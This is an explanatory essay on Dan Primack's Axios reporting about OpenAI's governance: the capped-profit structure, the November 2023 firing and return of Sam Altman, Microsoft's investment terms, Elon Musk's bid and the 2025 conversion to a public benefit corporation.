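# Dan Primack's Axios reporting on OpenAI's governance and the funding of AI labs

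## Dan Primack's work and the OpenAI structure it examines

Dan Primack is a business editor at Axios, a US news company, and writes Pro Rata, its daily newsletter on venture capital, private equity and mergers. He now also covers OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and rivals such as Anthropic, because a few such firms raise enough money to move the figures for the whole US venture market. He repeatedly asks who controls an AI company that needs more capital than donors can supply, and whether its investors have invested wisely. The answers to both questions depend on the unusual legal structure that OpenAI built between 2015 and 2023.

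### From peHUB to Axios

Primack took up the private equity beat in 2000. Before that, he had covered private debt for a trade publication and co-founded a newspaper for teenagers in Roxbury, Massachusetts, according to Talking Biz News' *Fortune steals Primack away from Reuters* (2010). In September 2002, at one of the companies that later merged into Thomson Reuters, he started a morning email about private deals. It started with about 300 readers. When he left in 2010, it had 60,000, according to his farewell posts on peHUB, the website he launched alongside the email.

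In another post from those last weeks, Primack revisited his argument from a year earlier that Andreessen Horowitz's first fund, at $300 million, was too big for a firm with two partners. He wrote that the argument still made sense to him "at least in theory", but that the firm had already invested most of the money and had become the hottest in the business after Sequoia. Both firms later became OpenAI shareholders.

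Primack moved to Fortune on 7 September 2010 and started a daily email there called The Term Sheet. In his first post, *Greetings, Salutations & Solicitations* (2010), he told readers that he spent most of his day on original reporting and aimed to tell them something they did not already know. "Sometimes I fail and fall into pure commentary," he added.

Primack moved to Axios six years later. Roush (2016), in *Primack leaving Fortune for new venture*, relayed an interview in which Primack said he wanted to join something new from the start, a media start-up from two Politico veterans, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen. Bulldog Reporter, which tracks media hiring, listed him as the business editor of Axios before the site launched in January 2017. VandeHei told Nieman Lab that he was looking for reporters with expertise and a following, and gave Primack as an example. Primack remains at Axios,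 and Fischer and Primack (2026), in *Puck in advanced talks with RedBird*, reported in August 2026 on the possible sale of a media company.

In the 2016 interview, Primack also remarked that venture capital, for an industry devoted to innovation, "does not change very much". His Axios page lists an April 2026 story headlined "Venture capital is not what it was", a change due in large part to AI.

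### How Pro Rata is made, and for whom

Primack described his method to Peter Kafka in an episode of the podcast Recode Media released on 17 January 2019. In the excerpt that Talking Biz News printed, he says each issue of his newsletter has 30 or 40 very short news items with links to reports elsewhere, because he is not going to analyse 40 deals in a day and nobody wants to read that. He builds the newsletter differently from most others at Axios, mainly out of habit. As he did at Fortune, he aims to tell readers something new and send them to work feeling prepared.

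Axios's Pro Rata has kept its format. The 15 April 2026 edition opens with a short column, followed by the deal Primack considers the day's most important and then dozens of others under headings such as venture capital deals, public offerings and fundraising. The column follows the Axios house style, in which bold labels mark the steps of an argument. Primack began that day's column by reporting that US start-ups had raised a record amount in one quarter, more than in any full year except 2021 and 2025. Under "Yes, but", he noted that investment had fallen from the previous quarter if five transactions were excluded. He added that the data counted all of OpenAI's $122 billion round, although the company had received only a small portion of the cash. Under "The bottom line", he concluded that an industry of underdogs and moonshots was turning into one of front-running.

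The column contains something like a bear case and a bull case, though Primack doesn't use those labels in it. In a single sentence, he calls collecting stakes in famous companies a fund marketing scheme and allows that it may prove the safest and smartest way to make money.

Much of the rest comes from conversations. Axios's Pro Rata of 5 February 2026 reported that a shell company had raised $260 million from the public and added, from an unnamed source, that the total would end up nearer $300 million. Axios's Pro Rata of 20 May 2026 started from a banker's remark that buyouts of technology companies were "frozen" and checked it against deal data. Such buyouts totaled $9.3 billion worldwide in April and May together, against $52.6 billion in March alone. The column attributed the drop to uncertainty about AI, and named Anthropic's Claude first.

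Primack's readers are largely the people involved in the deals he covers. At the end of 2025, Axios's Pro Rata newsletter asked them for one-line predictions, and its 23 December issue printed a selection from the hundreds it received. Of the fourteen about AI, twelve came from people at investment firms. One was that AI valuations would be marked down, another was that Anthropic would pass OpenAI in revenue, and none concerned whether anyone can keep advanced AI systems under control. Readers who write in are self-selected, and an editor chose among them, but the predictions are still a fair indication of whom Primack is writing for.

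This position is useful for covering OpenAI. A reporter who talks to bankers and fund managers every day learns the terms of a deal as well as its headline price, and general coverage can easily miss the gap between the $122 billion announced and the much smaller sum actually wired. He also hears early when investors lose confidence. But these sources have money at stake in what he prints, and their interests shape what he covers. Technical safety, meaning whether AI systems behave as their makers intend and what happens if they do not, is mostly absent. The nearest thing to it in the April issue was an entry on a start-up that had raised $8.3 million to build "guardrails" for AI agents. When the White House settled which models its testing framework would cover, Axios's Pro Rata of 5 August 2026 gave the news one line, with credit to another Axios reporter, and went on to a new venture fund.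 That is a reasonable division of labour within a newsroom, but Pro Rata's readers learn far more about who can overrule OpenAI's managers than about which decisions might require it.

### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2023

OpenAI began as a charity. Its founding announcement of 11 December 2015 described a nonprofit research company "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", with Sam Altman and Elon Musk as co-chairs and $1 billion in commitments from its backers (OpenAI, 2015). The founders were worried about Google and did not want a company that answered to shareholders to be the one that built artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter by legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees who opposed the company's later restructuring. OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms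 humans at most economically valuable work. By the letter's figures, donors eventually gave $130.5 million, about an eighth of what the backers had pledged.

Training large AI models takes a lot of computing power, and OpenAI concluded that it would need billions of dollars. On 11 March 2019, it announced OpenAI LP, a new "capped-profit" company under the nonprofit (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could own stakes in the company and profit from them up to a limit. Anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit.

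The nonprofit's board kept control of the company, whose first duty was to OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles that put the benefit of humanity first. Investors signed agreements accepting that the Charter took priority, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". This condition appeared in a large purple box at the start of the paperwork. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on matters where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. OpenAI counted every decision about payouts among these. The Charter also committed OpenAI to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. On paper, investors would have no say in that decision.

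In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who have a fiduciary (legal) duty to act in their interest, but OpenAI's investors elected no directors. The nonprofit owned a management company that controlled the business, as TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* explains, while employees and most investors held their interests through a separate holding company. According to a second letter from Not for Private Gain, the business had also changed its duties by contract to match the nonprofit's, so that the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce the mission at every level. In *Testimony of Sam Altman before the US Senate*, from May 2023, Altman presented these arrangements to legislators as safeguards, telling them that the nonprofit's principal beneficiary "is humanity, not OpenAI investors".

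The board could therefore dismiss the chief executive without consulting investors, as it did with Altman that November. Writing in the Fortune newsletter that Primack had founded, Mathews (2023) reported in *How OpenAI’s unusual governance structure backfired* that the venture investors had little protection. Firms such as Tiger Global and Sequoia had bought in through tender offers, which are organised purchases of shares from employees and other existing holders, and had no board seats. Investment documents that Fortune reviewed contained nothing like a "key man" clause, the usual protection for investors against the loss of a particular executive.

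OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If the share came to $800 million, the cap would not apply and the nonprofit would get nothing from that stake.

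TechCrunch worked through the $10 million example on the day of the announcement and reported the complaint that profits under such a cap were limited in name only. It suggested that a multiple of 10 or 20 might have been enough to limit them. OpenAI defended the cap by saying that early investors were taking a large risk and that success would create orders of magnitude more value than it owed them. Whether the cap was generous to the public depended on what one thought OpenAI would become. Nearly all of the gains would flow to the nonprofit if OpenAI built AGI and AGI was worth what its founders supposed, but the investors might keep everything if it became only a very successful software company.

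The 100x cap applied only to that first round, which did not include Microsoft, as Fortune (2019) reported that July. Later investors negotiated their own caps. *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a forum post that corrects the common misunderstanding on this point, cites Altman's 2021 remark that the multiple was in "single digits". It also cites press reports that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, a change OpenAI had not acknowledged. At that rate, the cap would double in just under four years and would barely limit returns after a couple of decades.

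Legal scholars have doubted that such a board could resist its funders. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find only one earlier case in which self-appointed guardians of a mission could override investors, at Ben & Jerry's under Unilever's ownership, and they judge that it failed. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Developments in the Law* points to a different weakness. OpenAI had limited its shareholders' power, but it still depended on scarce researchers and on large technology companies' computing resources, and both groups had been promised large shares of future profits. Staff who can resign and a supplier that runs the data centres are much harder for a board to ignore than an investor who has no vote.

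OpenAI came to see the structure as an obstacle to raising money. It wrote in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that its directors could not give direct weight to investors' interests under that structure. In October 2025, the company replaced it with a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

### What a venture fund owes its own investors

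A venture firm raises a fund from limited partners (LPs), typically pension funds, endowments and wealthy families, who commit the capital and let the firm choose the companies. The fund buys stakes in private companies, whose shares have no public market. It can usually return cash only when another company buys the start-up, the start-up goes public, or another investor buys the fund's stake. Until then, any gains exist only on paper, however high the latest valuation. When the cash comes in, the firm keeps its share of the profit and passes the rest to the LPs.

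LPs therefore watch DPI (distributions to paid-in capital), which is the cash a fund has paid out divided by the cash its LPs have put in. Axios's Pro Rata of 3 March 2026, using figures from the investment adviser Cambridge Associates, reported that the median DPI of US venture funds was below 1 for every starting year since 2015. An LP who paid $100 million into a typical 2016 fund had therefore got back less than $100 million, though the fund might still hold stakes worth a good deal more. The best quarter of funds had done much better, according to the column, but even among those the most recent starting year with a DPI of 2 was 2014.

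A venture fund that joined OpenAI's 2019 round became a limited partner in OpenAI LP and agreed that the Charter came before its own returns. The fund also had limited partners of its own, who expected cash. The terms OpenAI announced did not oblige the board to sell the company, list it or pay anyone by a given date, and only directors with no stake in the payouts would decide on them. The fund could sell some shares if there was a tender offer, but for the rest it had to wait for the board to act.

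## The November 2023 board crisis and Microsoft's position as investor

OpenAI's investors had accepted a board that they did not elect and that could put the mission ahead of their returns. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman without asking any of the investors. By the following Wednesday, Altman had a deal to return, and three of the four directors who had removed him were due to leave. Primack wrote about the crisis as it happened. Ten months earlier, he had looked at why Microsoft might want to buy OpenAI and why it could not.

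### Five days in November

The board had six members, including Altman and Greg Brockman, who was the company's president and the board's chairman. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI after CEO Sam Altman's bombshell firing* (2023) listed the other four as Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a director at a Georgetown University centre that studies security and technology. According to Brockman's account in Axios' *How Sam Altman's ouster went down, according to OpenAI's ex-president* (2023), Altman got a text from an OpenAI co-founder on Thursday night and knew by noon on Friday that he had been fired. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

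The board said publicly that it had fired Altman because he was not "consistently candid" with it. An internal memo that Axios obtained ruled out malfeasance and blamed a breakdown in communications. Neither explanation cited an incident that staff or investors could judge for themselves. By Saturday afternoon, investors were trying to get Altman reinstated while he discussed starting a new AI company, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s PR Challenge*. Brockman later told the interview programme Farnam Street that the company was a backup called "Phoenix", designed at Altman's house the morning after the firing.

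The weekend's negotiations failed. At about 3 a.m. New York time on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he had hired Altman and Brockman to run an AI research group (Fortune, 2023), and OpenAI named Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, its new interim chief. According to a report that Axios relayed, the board had also approached Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about a merger and about taking Altman's job, but he turned down both.

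More than 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to quit for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought Altman back, according to Rev's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup and What it Means for the Future of AI*. Sutskever, who had led the move against Altman, said he deeply regretted it and signed the letter himself, as Axios (2023) noted that afternoon. On Wednesday OpenAI announced a deal in principle for Altman's return.

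### What Primack made of it

In a one-sentence comment in Axios's explainer of 19 November, Primack called OpenAI's structure highly unusual and not a typical playbook, but credited it with helping to cover the "massive computing costs" of running ChatGPT. That is right if the alternative was a charity, since donations had fallen far short of what OpenAI needed. An ordinary company could also have raised the money, probably with less explanation. Unlike an ordinary company, the capped-profit arrangement let OpenAI take the money and leave the nonprofit's board in charge, and investors were just then discovering the drawbacks of that control.

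On Monday 20 November, with Altman apparently bound for Microsoft, Primack joined the journalist Alex Kantrowitz for a half-hour episode of Big Technology Podcast, *Sam Altman To Microsoft, OpenAI In Flux* (2023). They discussed whether Altman would stay at Microsoft, how the board's structure had made the firing possible and how the balance among AI companies would shift. They finished by rating winners and losers, and Primack made a "bold prediction". In Big Technology's *Sam Altman To Microsoft*, Kantrowitz concluded that Microsoft "wins big" because Altman would now report to Nadella with no nonprofit above him, but the plan for Altman to join Microsoft lasted less than two days.

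In Axios's Pro Rata newsletter of 21 November 2023, Primack wrote that Altman and Brockman would probably still return to OpenAI, and by the next day they had agreed to. He also noted that Microsoft's shares had reached a record high on Monday after the company announced it was hiring the two men. The shares had since slipped a little, he wrote, perhaps because Nadella had hedged in television interviews about where they would end up.

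Most of that column was about boards. Primack argued that too many venture capitalists had ignored corporate governance or played it down for fear of missing out on a deal. In his view, a good board leaves daily management alone, helps with large strategic decisions and can protect shareholder value even when some investors have no seat on it. He wrote that a bad board, or none, "creates the conditions for chaos", citing Twitter and the failed crypto exchange FTX. He called OpenAI's board "dysfunctional" but noted that it "didn't pick itself", and wrote that the investors then loudly backing Altman must be kicking themselves for not having pressed him to refill board seats once held by people such as Reid Hoffman.

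The vote count supports his argument. Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a director of Microsoft, had left OpenAI's board in March 2023, citing his plans to invest in companies that might use its software. Will Hurd, a former congressman, left to run for president. If both had stayed or been replaced, the board would have had eight directors, and the four who removed Altman would have been one vote short of a majority. Semafor reported that Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving, which suggests the decision was not entirely his own.

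Primack's standard fits OpenAI less well because he was judging the board partly by whether it preserved shareholder value, and OpenAI's founders had designed the board so that it didn't have to. The venture firms could press Altman about board vacancies, but their shares gave them no right to fill one. A fuller board might have stopped the firing, or at least explained it better, but it would have had no greater duty to investors.

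In Axios's Pro Rata of 22 November 2023, Primack blamed the outcome on a small group of effective altruists, whose attempt to push Altman aside had left him with "even more power than he had before". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its followers worry about catastrophe from AI.) Primack added that if the directors feared Altman was bypassing safety guardrails, they had made it easier for him to do so.

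Altman returned with less formal power, having lost the board seat he held before the firing. The new board initially consisted of its chairman, Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce; the economist Larry Summers; and D'Angelo. But Primack was describing practical power, and he seems to have been right about that, because any later director who considered dismissing Altman would remember what had happened to the directors who did. The label "effective altruists" is less accurate, because it doesn't fit OpenAI's chief scientist or D'Angelo, the head of Quora, and there was no majority to fire Altman without them.

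### What Microsoft had bought

Primack had already written about Microsoft's relationship with OpenAI, which decided the crisis. In *Microsoft's future with ChatGPT creator OpenAI*, published by Axios on 6 January 2023, he and Ina Fried asked whether Microsoft would try to buy OpenAI outright. They thought it had good reason to, since it had no comparable business of its own and more than $100 billion in cash, and OpenAI's price kept climbing. But Microsoft was already in an antitrust fight over its purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard, and its internal ethics bureaucracy would probably slow OpenAI down. Leaving OpenAI independent also let Microsoft use the technology "without owning responsibility for its thornier aspects".

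The larger obstacle was that OpenAI did not intend to sell, "not now, not ever". Primack and Fried attributed this to the cap on returns and the limit on directors' financial stakes, which left most of the people who would have to approve a sale with nothing to gain from it. They understood the board's incentives well ten months before the firing. Those incentives explain the firing equally well, because directors who held no shares would not lose money if the shares fell.

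The same article noted that much of Microsoft's first investment, $1 billion in 2019, came as credits for Azure, its cloud computing service. Such credits are very valuable to a company that trains AI models, but it can spend them only with the investor. Primack and Fried added that nearly everyone believed OpenAI had raised another round since then, although OpenAI would not comment. On 23 January OpenAI (2023) confirmed that Microsoft had invested again in 2021 and announced a third, "multi-billion dollar" investment. OpenAI said Azure would remain the exclusive cloud provider for all its research and products, and the nonprofit would still govern the company.

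Microsoft would not disclose the amount of its investment. A spokesperson told GeekWire that the deal was not financially material to the company, while Bloomberg put it at $10 billion over several years. Added to Microsoft's earlier investments, that made the total about $13 billion, the figure that WNYC's *Regulating Big Tech and AI* and many others cited during the crisis. According to press reports in January, Microsoft would receive 75% of what OpenAI earned until Microsoft had recovered its investment, and would then hold a 49% stake. On those terms, OpenAI would have to earn about $13.3 billion for Microsoft to recover $10 billion.

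Microsoft's investment gave it no seat on OpenAI's board and no vote on who ran the company. The contract also favoured OpenAI in the event that it reached AGI, because Microsoft's licences would not extend to that system, as Fortune (2024) explained. When the board dismissed Altman, it told Microsoft roughly one minute before it told the public, according to Neuron Makers. By then "not material" was out of date, because Microsoft had built OpenAI's models into Windows, Office and the programming service GitHub. Semafor judged that any trouble with the technology would have a material effect on the profits of Microsoft, a $2.75 trillion company.

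Nadella said publicly that surprises of this sort were "not good" and that he would ensure changes to OpenAI's governance, as Fortune (2023) reported on 20 November. He had no formal means of making those changes, but Microsoft had the computing power, and rights to OpenAI's intellectual property that would let it keep running the current models on its own servers if the relationship broke down. Once he offered jobs to Altman and then to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to follow, Microsoft was close to having most of what a buyer would have paid for. Primack and Fried had been right that the nonprofit could refuse to sell the company, but it had no power to stop the staff from resigning.

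Microsoft still did not get control. At the end of November, *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) cited reports that the enlarged board would have no seats for Microsoft or the venture investors. OpenAI instead gave Microsoft a non-voting observer. An observer before the crisis would have given Nadella more than a minute's warning of Altman's firing, but not the power to stop it.

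### The $86 billion tender offer

Besides their loyalty, OpenAI's employees had money at stake. When the board acted, the company was preparing a tender offer for employees' shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, up from $29 billion in the January 2023 tender. Ignoring any dilution, shares worth $1 million at the January price would have sold for nearly $3 million.

A tender was the main way for employees to turn their shares into cash, and the buyers could still walk away. Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, told the technology podcast network TWiT that employees "were looking at millions of dollars each" and believed their equity would be worthless if Altman left. Beltran (2023) reported in Fortune that venture investors were fighting for Altman's return because OpenAI might become worthless without him, and that some were considering suing the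 board.

This makes the motives behind the staff letter harder to judge than they seemed at the time. The employees accused the directors of lacking competence, judgement and care for the mission, and many surely meant it. But an employee who left for Microsoft would have given up the tender, so the threat paid off financially only if it worked or if the shares had already lost their value. Either way, employees had a financial incentive to sign. The profit cap limited investors' long-run returns but did not weaken this incentive, since an employee who sold in the tender would have the cash within months. By May 2024, with Altman back in charge, Fortune was calling OpenAI an $80 billion start-up.

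### Whether the board did its job

On one reading, the board did what its founders had set it up to do. The directors owed their duty to the mission, and every investor had signed papers accepting that. Altman had offered the board as a reason to trust OpenAI. "The board can fire me. I think that's important," he told Bloomberg that summer, a remark Fortune (2023) recalled during the crisis. Directors who oversee a technology they consider dangerous depend on what the chief executive tells them. If they conclude that they cannot rely on it, they can act without evidence of a crime. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* pointed out that Toner had the power under the charter to halt the company's work on AGI, and dismissing one executive is a much smaller step. Even the approach to Anthropic, which looked to investors like vandalism, is easier to defend if the directors owed their duty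 to humanity and not to the share price. The AI critic Gary Marcus found the reversal alarming. He argued that, whatever the board's reasons had been, it was a bad sign if investors could overpower it so easily.

Later evidence somewhat strengthens this case. During the crisis, most accounts, including Primack's, tied the dispute to the speed of development and commercialisation, though he added that its core remained unclear. Hagey's reporting puts more weight on trust. Sutskever and Murati brought the board evidence about Altman's conduct. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, the directors came to distrust him but failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. Murati briefly replaced him, then supported his return. Her text messages with Altman from those days became public in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which opened in Oakland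 on 27 April 2026, according to StationLM's podcast summary *The Unlikely Anthropic & SpaceX Marriage*. The same summary mentions 2018 emails showing doubts about whether OpenAI was worth a Microsoft investment. Evidence that two senior executives had complained about Altman makes the firing look less like an ideological dispute about AI risk, though it does not show that the directors handled it well.

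The opposing view accepts that the board had legal rights but holds that they were of very little use. OpenAI depended on researchers, computing power and a continuing supply of money. The researchers could resign, Microsoft owned the computers, and the money came from investors whom the board had no duty to please. One of Fortune's interviewees thought it strange that a venture needing so much capital would give its investors no voice, and Third Point, a hedge fund with a large holding in Microsoft, called the result "stunningly poor governance". People with no formal say used the leverage they had. On this view, the board could dismiss Altman only by wrecking the company. If the staff had left, the directors would have had a mission but nobody to carry it out, while the same people built the same models for a corporation with ordinary duties to its shareholders. Lawfare listed "illusions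 about using corporate governance to engage in AI governance" among the losers.

The two sides disagree most about whether a more capable board could have won. This board lost the staff's support before it had properly made its case. It gave almost no reasons for its decision, surprised Microsoft, its main supplier, and acted when employees were about to be paid through a tender offer. Directors who had prepared senior staff and published their evidence might have kept enough employees to carry on. However, OpenAI would still have depended on Microsoft's data centres, and the next board would have faced larger tender offers. The episode is strong evidence that an unprepared board cannot hold out against its staff and its supplier together, but weaker evidence that no board could.

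Primack was closer to the second camp on the outcome, but he did not conclude from it that governance was futile. He thought Altman and the investors had let the board decay and were now facing the consequences, and he told readers with no money in OpenAI to check their own portfolios. Neither of his two columns discusses the board's duty to the mission. The directors were apparently divided over how fast to develop and sell the technology, but Primack wrote that it hardly mattered who won, because "that racehorse has already left the barn."

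## OpenAI's restructuring and Elon Musk's challenge to it

Axios' *OpenAI weighs shift to for-profit structure as it finalizes funding deal* (2024) reported that OpenAI had begun weighing changes to its governance soon after Altman's return. By September 2024, it planned to remove its business from the nonprofit's control and issue ordinary shares with no cap on profits. Over the next thirteen months, it negotiated with investors, Microsoft and two attorneys general, and rejected a takeover bid from Elon Musk. The final structure included ordinary shares but left the nonprofit formally in control.

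### Funding with a deadline

In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, which Primack had identified as the largest venture capital round ever. Under an unusual condition reported in Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024), investors could ask for their money back if OpenAI had not moved to a for-profit structure within two years.

This clause put pressure on the nonprofit's directors, although the investors still had no vote. The directors could formally decide that the mission required the old structure. But OpenAI was raising the money in order to spend it, and a board that rejected the restructuring in 2026 might have had to repay $6.6 billion that was already spent. Axios' *OpenAI's corporate soul at risk* (2024) pointed out that a refund would jeopardise the mission much more directly than the restructuring would.

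Axios's Pro Rata of 3 October 2024 more or less assumed the conversion would happen and looked ahead to a stock market listing. It argued that $6.6 billion would not be enough and that public markets could supply far more, particularly since OpenAI did not want investors who also backed its top competitors. The column concluded that OpenAI "must eventually go public if it's to fulfill its promise", because it would need the money and its venture backers had no other viable exit.

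The investors' case for restructuring rests mostly on their need to sell their shares eventually. Venture funds have to return cash to their limited partners, but few companies could afford to buy OpenAI at $157 billion, and public shareholders would probably be wary of shares with capped returns in a company whose directors could put humanity's interests ahead of theirs. The column did not discuss what the nonprofit should receive for giving up control.

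OpenAI confirmed its plan on 27 December. The business would become a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), according to Fortune (2024). *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business* (Ghaffary, 2024) reported that the nonprofit would sit alongside the new corporation, no longer above it. OpenAI argued that a successful business would leave the nonprofit better funded and better able to pursue its mission.

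Critics doubted that the new form would protect the mission. Jens Dammann, a law professor at the University of Texas, noted in Axios's September article that a Delaware PBC can become an ordinary corporation "through a simple charter amendment". He added that investors may push a PBC to abandon its social goals even without such an amendment. Linda Sugin, a law professor at Fordham, told Axios that a reorganisation that allowed AI to destroy the world would be inconsistent with the charity's original purposes.

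SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate and the next big investor, set an earlier deadline when it agreed in spring 2025 to provide most of a $40 billion round. If OpenAI had not restructured by 31 December, SoftBank could cut its share from $30 billion to $20 billion, reducing the round to $30 billion, according to NBC Philadelphia's *OpenAI funding round could be cut by $10 billion*. The restructuring needed approval from both Microsoft and California's attorney general, as Fortune (2025) noted, so a delay by either could cost OpenAI $10 billion.

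### Musk's bid as a price marker

Under US tax law, money and assets donated to a charity must stay in the charitable sector. If the charity becomes a business, the business generally has to pay fair market value for them, as Fortune (2024) explained. OpenAI's board chairman, Bret Taylor, promised that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake". But control of OpenAI had no market price, and the directors who would approve the amount also oversaw the company that would pay it.

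Reports in autumn 2024 put the nonprofit's compensation at about $37.5 billion in shares, or at least 25% of the new company. Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?* relayed experts' fears that this might be too little. By late January the Financial Times had reported that the nonprofit might get only around $30 billion, according to Obsolete's *Why Did Elon Musk Just Offer to Buy Control of OpenAI*.

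On 10 February 2025, Musk, his AI company xAI and several investment firms offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The details became public two days later in a letter of intent, reported in *Read the full letter of intent Elon Musk’s lawyer sent to OpenAI* (Mathews, 2025). Altman refused and offered to buy Twitter for $9.74 billion.

In the Axios AM newsletter of 11 February (Axios, 2025), Primack and Ina Fried thought Musk was partly trolling, partly upstaging an AI summit in Paris and partly trying to slow down a rival that had made inroads with President Trump. They considered it extremely unlikely that he would get the nonprofit's assets, but wrote that he won either way. Axios's Pro Rata of the same day explained one way he could win. His offer set a "price floor" that Altman might need to clear to buy the assets from the nonprofit.

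The price floor depended on the attorneys general, who oversee charities. If the directors had turned down $97.4 billion in cash and then accepted a $37.5 billion stake in a company that Altman ran, they would have had to explain to the attorneys general why the charity should take so much less. Musk's offer could have this effect even if OpenAI rejected it, and making it cost him very little.

Primack and Fried also gave the board's best reply, which was that a mission-driven board need not take the most lucrative offer. Twitter's board, which Taylor had also chaired, owed a duty to shareholders and so forced Musk to complete his purchase when he tried to back out. OpenAI's mission is a good reason for refusing Musk, since directors could reasonably believe that selling to a competitor would damage it at any price, but it is a much weaker reason for letting someone else have the same assets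 cheaply. OpenAI could respond that it couldn't offer future funders the equity it gave the nonprofit, a trade-off that Obsolete described, but taken far enough, that argument would justify giving the charity nothing.

The bid was also an imperfect measure of the assets' value, because a competitor may pay extra to remove a rival. Fortune (2025) reported that Musk's lawyers soon said he would withdraw the offer if the board halted the conversion and stopped offering the charity's assets for sale. Axios' *Musk lawyers say he'll drop bid for OpenAI* (2025) reported that many observers saw the offer as a gambit to raise the price. The bid may also have affected control of OpenAI. Nolan (2025) wrote in *OpenAI considers new powers for its nonprofit board* that within about a week OpenAI was reportedly considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off hostile bids.

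### The nonprofit keeps control

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI gave up the most disputed part of its plan and said the nonprofit would continue to control the business, which would still become a PBC with no profit cap. Fortune (2025) reported that Altman told employees the board had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, either of whom could have blocked the restructuring. The previous autumn, Axios had quoted three jurists who called Delaware "remarkably hands-off" in regulating nonprofits. However, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) reported that the state's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, now said she would review whether the nonprofit retained "appropriate control".

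OpenAI's original plan had combined ordinary shares with independence from the nonprofit. When OpenAI retreated from independence but kept the shares, Altman reportedly said that the SoftBank deal was still on track, and SoftBank sent the last $22.5 billion in December, according to SiliconANGLE's *SoftBank reportedly finalizes OpenAI investment with $22.5B cash infusion* (2025). Investors either cared much more about the profit cap than about who controlled the company, or doubted that the nonprofit would ever again use its control against them. The second explanation is easy to believe after the events of November 2023.

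By September OpenAI was promising the nonprofit at least $100 billion in equity, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Realignment to Give Nonprofit Over $100 Billion Stake* (2025). The company completed the restructuring on 28 October at a valuation of about $500 billion. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26%, worth about $130 billion, and received a warrant entitling it to more shares under certain conditions.

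The $37.5 billion, $97.4 billion and $130 billion figures value different things at different dates, so they don't by themselves show a rising price for which Musk might claim some credit. The $37.5 billion was the value, at an autumn 2024 valuation, of the stake the nonprofit would reportedly have received for giving up control. Musk's $97.4 billion was a cash offer in February 2025 for the assets themselves. The $130 billion was the paper value of the foundation's shares in October 2025, and the foundation also kept control.

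The nonprofit's stake in OpenAI barely changed, from a reported 25% to 26%. At the earlier valuation of $150 billion, 26% would have been worth only $39 billion, so nearly all of the increase in the stake's value came from investors valuing OpenAI more highly. The nonprofit did somewhat better than the percentages suggest, because new investors would have diluted a 25% stake granted in 2024. Still, if Musk's bid improved the terms, that is easier to see in the nonprofit's continued control than in the size of its stake.

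### What Microsoft gained and gave up

Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft exchanged its capped share of profits for 27% of the new corporation, worth about $135 billion. It also kept access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, now including AGI models, according to Fortune (2025). An independent panel would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. Until the panel verified such a claim, Microsoft would reportedly keep receiving roughly 20% of OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI also committed to spending $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud services, about nineteen times the roughly $13 billion Microsoft had invested.

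Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reported that Microsoft, in return, gave up its exclusive cloud rights and its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts, and got no rights to OpenAI's hardware products. OpenAI could now buy computing power from any supplier, which made it less dependent on Microsoft, whose job offers had helped defeat the board in 2023. But the nonprofit lost some leverage. Under the old terms, Microsoft's rights ended when the nonprofit's board decided that OpenAI had reached AGI. Now outsiders had to confirm that decision, and Microsoft would keep its access even if they did.

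The companies revised their agreement again in April 2026. Axios headlined its story of 27 April "OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties as Musk trial begins".

### Whether the charity gave up too much

OpenAI could say that its critics had won on control. The critics replied that control of a public benefit corporation (PBC) was worth less than what the nonprofit had before. The old business legally had to serve the mission, whereas a PBC has to balance the mission against profit. According to Transformer's *Who will ‘control’ OpenAI?*, Brockman had said this was why the founders did not originally choose a PBC.

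Fortune (2025) asked in May whether new investors could dilute the nonprofit's control, given that Altman expected AGI to cost trillions of dollars. The foundation holds only 26%, so its control has to rest on special rights rather than the number of its shares. Dilution would then reduce its wealth but not necessarily its power. The harder question is whether the foundation would use that power. The old board had a stronger legal position and still lost to OpenAI's staff and main supplier within five days. The change in duties therefore seems less important in a crisis, though it could matter a great deal to an attorney general bringing a case.

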